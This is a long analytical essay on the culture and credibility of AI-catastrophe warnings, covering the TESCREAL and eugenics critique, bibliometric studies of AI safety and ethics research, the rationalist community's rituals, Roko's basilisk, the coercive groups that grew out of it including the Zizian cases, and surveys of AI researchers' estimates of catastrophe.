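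Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone at the companies believes in the whole bundle of ideologies. Globaia, in a digest of their paper, notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and Torres has friends at DeepMind who are critical of the ideologies. The theory therefore mainly explains why the companies were founded, and much less why an engineer who joined one in 2024 is frightened.

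### The line to eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by selective breeding. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name during the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the late twentieth century, when people began hoping to improve humanity with genetic engineering and other new technology, and they count the TESCREAL ideologies as part of it. Data & Society, a research institute, has hosted a discussion between them and Anita Say Chan, whose 2025 book *Predatory Data* similarly traces the way today's technology companies collect data back to the eugenicists.

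The evidence for this descent is uneven. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But today's transhumanist movement dates from the late 1980s and may have taken little more than the name from him.

The evidence about attitudes is harder to dismiss. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. His 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he didn't consider it urgent. Microsoft's 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement in which 52 academics defended IQ testing and asserted that races differ in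 average intelligence.

These examples show that some influential people held or tolerated ugly views about race, and that some definitions of machine intelligence drew on a dubious literature about human intelligence. But eugenics rightly horrifies people mostly because of what governments did to people against their will, and the examples don't show that wanting to cure ageing is eugenics in that sense. Gebru and Torres would answer that a project can hurt the same people without coercing them if its leaders value intelligence above everything else and decide among themselves what the future should be like.

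Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Engineers can test a program for diagnosing a disease by checking its diagnoses, but nobody can write a test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also think nobody knows how to make such a machine safe, would stop the same projects. But Torres points out that even the most frightened rationalists hope to build superintelligence once they know how to make it safe.

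### Whose extinction?

Torres also makes a complaint about vocabulary that is useful even to readers who reject the eugenics argument. Many longtermists use "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants we may have, including digital ones. By that definition, our species could disappear within a decade without human extinction having occurred. "Existential catastrophe", in Bostrom's sense, also covers a future in which people survive comfortably for a million years but never develop much further. Torres therefore argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe in this sense would be a catastrophe for most people.

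Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, put it even more strongly, telling Hendrix that for these thinkers "existential risk is humans continuing to exist". This is unfair to most people who now warn about AI. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### How a field keeps itself going

Shazeda Ahmed studied the same circles as a social scientist. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting a close-knit group at AI events who worried about superintelligence, some wearing effective-altruist clothing. They told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. In 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money began to reach them, she decided to find out how they attracted outsiders. She remembers asking her co-authors why the work would still matter if the community had dissolved a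 year later, but the community grew.

Ahmed and her colleagues call these people an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, they studied how such a community develops and maintains itself by examining four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforce one another. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. The same community has then shaped her friendships, her career and which problems she considers important.

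The student resembles real people, but the study gives no count of them, and a description of four activities can't show what share of a lab's staff took that path. It can't show that the community is wrong either, since cancer researchers also have conferences, prizes and career advice, and pass their assumptions on to students.

It matters more whether members can gain by disagreeing. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund put the chance that AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe at 15 per cent, and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could move its estimate below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. Few fields offer that much money for criticism of their premises. However, the fund's own staff would have judged whether they had been persuaded, and FTX went bankrupt less than two months later.

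### Extinction and present harms

Gebru, Ahmed and many others in AI ethics complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that are already happening. In 2023, for example, an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, and he replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Tegmark's remark is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that people will go on living with whatever surveillance the authorities have built. Ahmed's complaint is more practical. She told Hendrix that legislators have limited time, and that speculative risks take it away from problems for which researchers already have testable solutions. She gave the example of AI-assisted bioweapons, since instructions for making such weapons have been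 online for as long as the internet has existed. If a harm never occurs, the law against it may have been a waste, but it may also have prevented the harm.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for the effects of this outlook in published research. They relied on Gebru and Torres for the field's ancestry and on Ahmed for how it is organised. They also used the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva and Oduro reasoned that if AI safety researchers think this way, they will call a danger to that man a catastrophe and classify harm to Black people as "bias".

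Researchers used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025. About 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

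Silva and Oduro admit that this result comes partly from their definitions, which classed most work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked how authors described racial harm, whichever field the paper belonged to. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race used the vocabulary of safety. In several of the others, researchers had found that a safety measure, software meant to remove toxic language, discriminates against speakers of African American English, but they still published the finding as ethics.

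Silva and Oduro found 91 papers that test models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, and race was not an important topic in any of them. This is a real gap, because such papers have a reason to name a community, whereas a paper about how a neural network stores facts has no particular reason to, whatever its authors believe about race. But race is a rare subject at machine-learning conferences generally, and the counts can't show whether the gap comes from an ideology rooted in eugenics or from the ordinary habits of engineers.

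The same counts also weaken the complaint about distraction, at least within research. While safety research was growing, ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 a year, which works out to a rise from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all papers, though their share fell to 4.2 per cent at the mainstream technical conferences. Only 28 safety papers were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or keeping control of AI systems. Nearly three-quarters of safety papers studied the inner workings of models, attacked them to find weaknesses, or trained them to behave as intended, and much of that work would be worth doing even if nobody had ever thought of extinction. These counts don't measure where legislators' attention or donors' money went, which is what Ahmed was worried about.

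### How far apart are the two fields?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped who had written papers together, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

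Roytburg and Miller also found that 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher included someone from the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people.

Their own checks make this finding less dramatic. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 53 per cent of the chains. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore arises because some authors have far more collaborators than others, and it has little to do with a feud. A safety author could reach an ethics author within five steps in 16.9 per cent of cases, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, so the separation is real but moderate. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields,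 which suggests that the two fields are not isolated from each other.

The study also makes no comparison with other neighbouring specialities. Researchers in computer vision and robotics may keep to themselves just as much, even though neither group accuses the other of eugenics. One likely cause of the separation is that people worried about existential risk built much of their intellectual world outside the universities, a history that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes.

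Ethics researchers and engineers each have some reason to avoid the other's field. Ethics researchers say that worrying about improbable disasters postpones justice for people suffering now. Engineers say they can rarely tell from calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller think the fields need each other, and suggest tests that would require a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly.

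### The argument from origins

Many people who read this history conclude that they can stop worrying about AI. They reason that the fear of AI catastrophe arose in a suspect tradition, that beliefs from such traditions are unreliable, and that we should therefore discount the fear. Critics of the rationalists often rely on this argument, and each step needs checking. Gebru and Torres don't put it so baldly, and their main target is the building of AGI.

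The claim that the fear arose in a suspect tradition is partly true. The detailed argument about goals and self-improvement reached the labs mostly through Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The claim also fits some individuals well. Talking Points Memo cites a newspaper profile of Coxon that places his formative years in London's rationalist circles.

But other people had the basic worry long before Yudkowsky. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had publicly refused to help the military build missiles. In 1960 he warned that as machines grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer", as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recalls. He also described what is now called the alignment problem, writing in the same essay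 that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

Later converts are harder to count as independent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to worry about AI risk after decades of research on neural networks, but by then Bostrom's book was famous.

**A belief isn't unreliable just because it arose in such a tradition.** Philosophers call judging a claim's truth by its origin the genetic fallacy. Galton, who named eugenics, also worked out correlation and regression. Researchers have since used these methods to show that a hospital program was referring too few Black patients for extra care. Galton's role is no reason to reject that finding, since anyone with the data can check the calculation.

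A better version of this premise is that the tradition would have produced a fear of AI whether or not AI was dangerous. Movements that promise a paradise often also predict an apocalypse, and it is flattering to belong to the few who can prevent one. Yudkowsky's reversal counts against this explanation because it went against what he and the other Extropians had hoped for, though it also gave him a more important role.

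The bundle also produced people who reject the argument or oppose caution altogether, including Goertzel, Hanson and More. Even within AI safety, *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the standard views than expected and a field divided on many important questions. Torres can reply that these people want the same future and disagree only about how to reach it. That may be so, but the dispute here is about how likely people are to die in the attempt. If the same tradition produced both people who accept the argument and people who reject it, coming from that tradition can't be what makes the first group wrong.

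Even if both premises were true, they would only justify discounting these people's fears as evidence, not concluding that AI is safe. Anyone who discounts those fears must also discount the optimism of Andreessen and Kurzweil, whose views come from the same bundle of ideologies.

The journalist Josh Marshall, who edits Talking Points Memo, strongly dislikes the ideas common among people who predict AI catastrophe, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In a September 2026 column he called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, which he abbreviates as ERL, a mixture of the absurd and the nonsensical. He wrote that it gives him a lot of pause to find so many of the people predicting doom in that world, but added, "But we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine." He says he lacks the knowledge to judge the danger himself.

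### When origins do matter

Most people are in Marshall's position, and for them the history matters more than the phrase "genetic fallacy" suggests. An argument that anyone can follow, such as Alexander's argument to Pinker from the progress of successive models, can be judged without knowing who made it. A p(doom) depends more on trust, because although Hubinger can give reasons for putting his above 10 per cent, no calculation leads from them to that number. Listeners have to rely on his judgement, so they are entitled to ask how he formed it, who taught him, and what he would have lost by concluding otherwise.

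The same applies to what lab employees say about unreleased models, which outsiders can't examine. It applies much less to the attack on Hugging Face, because investigators from outside OpenAI reviewed it and the victim was another company.

Origins can also affect the arguments, because they influence who has time to work on them. Clever people spent two decades, some of it with generous funding, refining the case that AI will kill everyone, while far fewer were ever paid to refine the case that it won't. Someone who reads both and finds the first more thorough may be noticing this difference in effort. Karnofsky took the experts' lack of a good reply as a reason to worry, but people rarely prepare a careful reply to something they find silly.

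Much of what Gebru and Torres object to in longtermism, such as the prediction of trillions of future digital people, concerns how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. A reader who rejects all of these claims still has to ask whether companies can control the AI they are building.

Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. When a colleague asked her whether the field had a custom of disclosing its funding, as research paid for by tobacco companies must, she said it was closer to the opposite. Without disclosure, a legislator who hears the same warning from a university group, a think tank and a charity can't tell whether they reached it independently, though undisclosed links don't make their conclusions false.

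## Does the community's insularity discredit its judgement?

Many people who distrust the rationalists don't look into the history of their ideas. They call the community a religion or a cult and ignore its predictions about the end of the world for that reason. These are different accusations. "Religion" can mean belief in gods or other supernatural powers, or whatever gives people fellowship, rituals and a shared story about life and death.

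"Cult" is harder to define. Reason's *Cult Country* (2021) reports that some sociologists use it for a group that depends on a living, charismatic leader, whereas other religions rely on established rituals and doctrines. By that definition, a circle of harmless teenage occultists might be a cult, and Scientology arguably stopped being one years ago. People who use the word as an accusation usually mean a group that controls its members' lives and makes it hard for them to disagree or leave. This meaning matters most here, because such control would keep members from correcting one another.

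Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suspects that people call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four of the five to ten traits they associate with cults. He thinks the rationalists obviously have one of these traits, a set of strong beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society, but the first campaigners against slavery had it too.

### A winter service in Berkeley

The rationalists fit the second meaning of "religion" fairly well, and the best evidence is their winter ritual, the Secular Solstice. Duncan describes the December 2025 solstice and links to Hayden Royster's report for Religion News Service, *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*. Raymond Arnold, a web developer and former Catholic, started the holiday in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. He now helps to run LessWrong and has described himself as a "village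 priest". At the 2025 event in Berkeley, he told the audience, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The lights dimmed as the programme grew more sombre and brightened again towards the end. According to a guest list, researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended.

Duncan writes, fairly, that the evening supplied everything religions have traditionally supplied, but some details in Royster's report make the congregation look less obedient. The service began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Anna Tchetchetkine, who co-directs the choir and works in policy at Google, said she was "not as doomy as Ray", though she found extinction plausible. Yudkowsky got up and said that going insane because the world is ending is "a skill issue". Arnold wrote afterwards that he didn't think it would be healthy to make pessimism about AI the theme every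 year. A small minority of the audience told him they had felt alienated or annoyed.

A ceremony has no bearing on whether a forecast is right, but it may make the forecast harder to abandon. Someone who has wept about extinction beside friends and colleagues has more to lose by later saying that the danger was exaggerated. The organisers could test this by asking attendees for their p(doom) before the service and again a few weeks later.

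The other religious comparisons vary in value. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025) calls Lighthaven, the community's conference campus, a temple and mentions its stained glass, which describes the place well but is little help in assessing anyone's judgement. The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman made a more serious point to Metz, that rationalists and effective altruists had built a well-funded ecosystem to "spread, amplify and validate their ideology". If the same donors pay for a claim and for the institutions that assess it, the assessment is less reliable.

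The rationalists' story about the future also resembles a prophecy, since it predicts that either paradise or destruction will come soon and that a few people saw it coming. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the quarrel between those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up a "clash of eschatologies", or rival doctrines about the end of the world. But Yudkowsky gives arguments that anyone can attack, rather than appealing, as prophets usually do, to a revelation that nobody else can inspect. Warnings of real dangers can also resemble prophecies. At the Solstice, the AI safety researcher Robert Miles read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on nuclear war, a danger that is real even though many people have prayed about it.

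Most rationalists are not religious in the first sense of the word. *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, in which a Christian who works on AI safety criticises the event, drew a reply that rejecting faith is "a defining feature of the community" and an unofficial test for full membership. If the reply is accurate, it is better evidence of insularity than the choir is, because the community screens people for their conclusions.

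### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko Mijic posted an argument that an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence would have a motive to punish everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do. It can't directly influence the past, but if people can foresee the punishment, some of them will help out of fear, so it has a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out such threats. By this reasoning, anyone who reads the argument learns of the machine and becomes a target, which is why people named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with its stare.

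The argument borrows from the rationalists' work on puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which a prediction of your choice affects what you get. It fails at the last step, because once the machine exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change what they did, so a benevolent machine has no reason to do it. Yudkowsky made this objection himself, and added that the blackmail would work only on people who knew far more about the future machine than anyone can. The argument also shares a difficulty with Pascal's wager, since a different machine might punish everybody who helped the first one, and a person who can't tell which is likelier has no reason to obey either.

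Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. Roko had mentioned somebody having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky feared that others would obsess over it or that some version of the argument might work. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, which calls the basilisk "AI hell", quotes him as saying that the discussion "caused actual psychological damage". The ban made the basilisk famous, and the LessWrong writer Gwern complained that everyone seemed to know who was afraid of it, although only a few members took it very seriously.

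The idea itself is weak evidence against the community, since its members quickly found what was wrong with it. The ban is more troubling. A site for testing arguments stopped people from discussing one because its founder judged it dangerous, and frightened readers could no longer find the refutations there. People have this kind of closed discussion in mind when they talk about cults, though the ban covered one topic and Yudkowsky didn't ask anyone to believe the argument.

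### Why coercive groups formed

Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, wrote the best account of its worst groups, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and interviewed ten people linked to them, including former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These personal ties gave Brennan unusual access but also made the account somewhat less detached.

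At Leverage Research, staff diagrammed one another's goals and beliefs using a home-made theory of psychology, then tried to live by the diagrams. Someone who reported that they didn't love their partner might leave them, even if they had only been irritated that day. Staff came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. By the end, according to Brennan's interviewees, deciding who should fetch the groceries could mean working around colleagues' beliefs in magic, and rival factions fought with occult rituals. No single leader was to blame. One trainer ran six-hour sessions that broke people down, and couldn't sleep because of the panic attacks the sessions had caused.

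Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Interviewees alleged sexual boundary violations and coercion to take drugs. One thought Dill's teaching that every kindness was hidden selfishness did more harm than either, because it took the interviewee a long time to trust people again.

Brennan puts part of the blame on the Sequences, which seem to promise that readers can learn to think their way out of their problems and help decide humanity's future. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, who are also the least able to leave a bad group. Rationalists admire people who act on whatever ideas convince them, even if it means breaking convention, which is dangerous when the idea is wrong. Members have also learned to distrust experts, but many can't work everything out alone, so they look for someone wiser. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people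 in two of the groups, told Brennan that they "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

Fear of AI makes this worse. Someone who expects extinction may see little point in being a nurse or a novelist. If they lack the skills for safety research, they may join any project that claims to help. Several interviewees also worried about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are good, because people can use the goal of saving the world to justify almost any demand on those working towards it.

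Brennan noticed that the groups that turned out well spent their time on outside tasks. Members of one early house learned to drive and got programming jobs, and one of Leverage's saner teams was building a cryptocurrency. The bad groups talked for ten hours at a stretch about psychology and each other. A programmer can tell when a program doesn't run, but there is no similar test for a theory about a housemate's motives.

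The rationalists' warnings about AI are predictions about the outside world, which is where Brennan thinks the community has done best. But the warnings rest partly on a theory of what a superhuman AI would want, and for many years the rationalists had no such system, or anything close to one, to check the theory against.

### The Zizians

Outsiders call the most violent group the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its leader. LaSota moved to the Bay Area, took up rationalism and fell out with the mainstream movement. The Advocate's *Who are the Zizians, a cult-like group led by a transgender woman?* reports that police arrested her and three associates at a protest against a rationalist group in 2019. The website Zizians.info tells readers not to join the group. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies forming a cult, according to WTOP's *A member of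 the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

News stories usually say the group is "linked to six deaths". The cases are these:

- **California, 2022.** Members allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, and he shot one of them, Emma Borhanian, dead. Two others are awaiting trial over the attack.
- **Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022.** Someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder. She denies it, and in court filings she has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and himself. The district attorney admitted "We don't have a smoking gun", but said that shell casings from her yard matched those at the scene, as WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* relates.
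- **California, January 2025.** Someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder, who Brennan says seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.
- **Vermont, 20 January 2025.** A border agent, David Maland, and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout at a traffic stop. Prosecutors say that Teresa Youngblut fired first and without warning. She has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers say agents already knew that Bauckholt's visa was valid when they decided to use force, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026).

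Two of the six dead were members of the group, one shot by the landlord and the other by a border agent. The charges against LaSota that WTOP listed in June 2026 concern trespassing, guns, drugs and obstructing an investigation, not a killing. *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, in The Independent, reported that seven people were in jail in February 2026 and that none of their cases had gone to trial. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that Youngblut's case had its first hearing in more than a year in late September. The prosecutors still have to prove who killed whom, and anyone explaining the group's motives is assuming that the charges are broadly right.

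Brennan makes that assumption, and argues that the violence came from a theory of decision-making that the group had defended for years, which says you should always escalate when somebody threatens you. The theory is partly sensible, because if everyone knows you never give in, nobody gains by threatening you. The same reasoning is a common answer to the basilisk. But if giving in does you 1 unit of harm and fighting does you 100, a reputation for fighting is worth having only if it prevents more than 99 of every 100 threats. It might prevent that many from a being that can predict you perfectly, but it won't from a landlord who wants his rent and doesn't know about your reputation.

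Brennan concedes that the group has no former members to interview and that anything said about its inner workings is speculative, yet the article states the motive firmly. Still, LaSota took such ideas so far that, according to her blog, she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

The commentator Ian Leslie (2025) acknowledges in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians. He thinks the movement's principles are not wrong in themselves but become volatile when people in a small, isolated group attach them to harmful ideas. Anna Salamon of CFAR goes further, saying that expecting either utopia or everyone's death is already part of the way towards a doomsday cult. But it is hard to judge what half a dozen bad groups show about the community without knowing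 how many form among, say, meditators or political activists. The Bay Area also produced intense groups devoted to the mind long before LessWrong.

These failures give outsiders a good reason not to let rationalists run their lives, but a weaker reason to dismiss a forecast about AI, because most of the failures were misjudgements about people.

### A record that can be scored

If rationalists had lost touch with reality, their judgements ought to turn out badly when they can be checked against events. Their favourite counterexample is Covid-19. Brennan writes that rationalists reached correct views while many others were saying that masks didn't work and only hypochondriacs worried. In late February 2020, rationalist bloggers were telling readers to prepare. On 29 February, the American surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying they were not effective.

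Rationalists also made wrong predictions. In December 2020 Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly Covid reports many of them relied on, warned that a more contagious variant would probably cause a huge wave of infections in the United States in the spring. The variant became dominant, but the spring wave was small compared with the winter's. And a group that worries about many unlikely catastrophes will be early to some that happen, so judging its record requires counting its false alarms too.

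Numerical forecasts are easier to grade. By early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had publicly estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put it at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Yudkowsky's 16 per cent scores (1 − 0.16)², or about 0.71, and Christiano's 8 per cent scores about 0.85. A forecast of 50 per cent would have beaten both, with a score of 0.25. Two of the people who had thought hardest about AI underestimated it, though Yudkowsky, the more alarmed of the two, did so by less. By Bayes' theorem, the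 result should double a neutral reader's odds that Yudkowsky's view of AI progress was better than Christiano's, if their forecasts really came from those views. This is modest evidence from one question, and it has to be weighed against Yudkowsky's earlier hope of superintelligence by 2005.

The Brier score does not help in judging people's p(doom) estimates. If no catastrophe happens, a person who said 10 per cent scores 0.01 and a person who said 1 per cent scores 0.0001. It takes a great many questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones by differences that small, and p(doom) concerns only one question.

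The olympiad forecasts also show open disagreement, which a cult in the controlling sense wouldn't allow. LessWrong published Karnofsky's case against giving money to Yudkowsky's own institute, and readers voted it one of the site's most popular posts. CFAR published an account of its mistakes over Dill in 2019. Asterisk, a magazine close to the community, printed Brennan's article and *Rat Traps*, in which Han asks whether rationalist blogging has entered the stage of imitation and decline. Criticism doesn't always change anything, though. Brennan notes that effective altruists have widely criticised their own habit of deferring to senior members, but many still do it.

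### Odd or closed?

*The Cult Deficit*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses an argument, based partly on Peter Thiel's writing, that every transformative business and every radical political movement contains something cultish. If so, an outsider can't use strangeness to tell the innovators from the cranks. Brennan has similarly argued that people become rationalists because they distrust authority and like knowledge that others reject, whether or not it is true.

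An odd community becomes unreliable when its members stop making up their own minds. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, all 101 will agree, but they will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Shared songs and slang don't make members' judgements less independent, but shared housing and employers might, because they make it awkward to disagree. So might a habit of deferring to whoever seems to have thought about a question longest.

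The rationalists' agreement about AI isn't forced, since Hanson, Christiano and others have argued with Yudkowsky in public for years without being driven out. But most members learned the argument that AI could be catastrophic from the same few writers, so their shared alarm probably counts as a handful of independent judgements rather than thousands.

### Who else should be in the room?

In 2026 some people close to AI safety argued against insularity themselves, mostly for political reasons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field was built on the idea that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's help or permission. Its members kept quiet partly because they feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The article grants that this fear wasn't paranoid, since Bostrom's bestseller helped to inspire OpenAI.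 But their silence left room for others, such as Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund that has reported raising more than $75 million. By contrast, a protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, the main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity.

Transformer connects this to violence. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, who had written online about existential risk. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in the chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development and which condemned the attack. The article suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable because experts had raised the alarm without building a movement that could turn fear into political action. This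 is speculation about one man, and the case against him is unproved. Large movements also have violent fringes. Within two days of the attack, police had arrested two other people over a shooting at the same house, and they reportedly had no connection with him.

The proposed remedy is to work with people who worry about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says people feel these problems now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Some in the field have feared that such allies would push extinction off the agenda.

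A broader movement would have more votes but not necessarily better judgement. People who fear for their jobs know no more than anyone else about what a superintelligence would do. Outsiders would improve the argument where they know something the rationalists don't. An economist might know more about how fast firms adopt a technology, for example, or a security engineer about what a program can break into. The most useful newcomers would be people who think the case for catastrophe is wrong and can say where, but a campaign looking for allies has little reason to recruit them.

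## What technology workers believe about AI catastrophe

Most of the evidence about technology workers' fears comes from people who publish research on AI. They are easy to survey because their papers list their names and often their email addresses. There is much less evidence about lab staff, safety specialists and ordinary programmers, who are harder to reach.

### Four surveys of researchers

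Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Her team writes to everyone it can find who has recently published at certain leading venues, which since 2023 have been five conferences and a journal. In the best-known question, quoted in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers estimate how likely AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also estimate when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

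| Fielded | Researchers analysed | Response rate | Median year for machines better at every task | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

In 2016 the team asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave extinction as an example, so the first figure in the last column isn't quite comparable with the others. The fourth wave came out in September 2026, but its answers were already 21 months old, so nobody who gave them had heard of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake.

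The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Because people tend to give round numbers, a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 51 researchers in a hundred say 5 per cent and 49 say 10, the median is 5, but if two of the 51 switch to 10, it becomes 10. Something like this seems to have happened. In 2024, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

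Respondents worried more about misinformation and manipulation than about extinction. Asked about things that might go wrong over the next thirty years, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 per cent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

They also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Since 51 per cent put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, at least 17 per cent of researchers must see that much risk without preferring a slowdown, assuming similar groups answered the two questions.

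### Who answers a survey about doom?

Some researchers think these surveys exaggerate the alarm, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their complaints about the 2023 wave. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions, because some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which he doesn't take for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Others noted that some of the survey team's money comes from funders linked to effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

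Grace has evidence against the most damaging possible bias, that frightened researchers were more likely to respond than calm ones. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered $50 to encourage people without strong feelings to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few quit when extinction came up. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else, and that result can't have come from people committed to preventing an AI catastrophe.

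This is a good defence of the 2023 figure but a less complete defence of the latest one, because the response rate has fallen in every wave and a lower rate leaves more room for worried researchers to be overrepresented. Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more made up 51 per cent of the respondents. If they were twice as likely to reply as the rest, halving their odds of 51 to 49 gives 25.5 to 49, so they would still make up about a third (34 per cent) of all the researchers invited.

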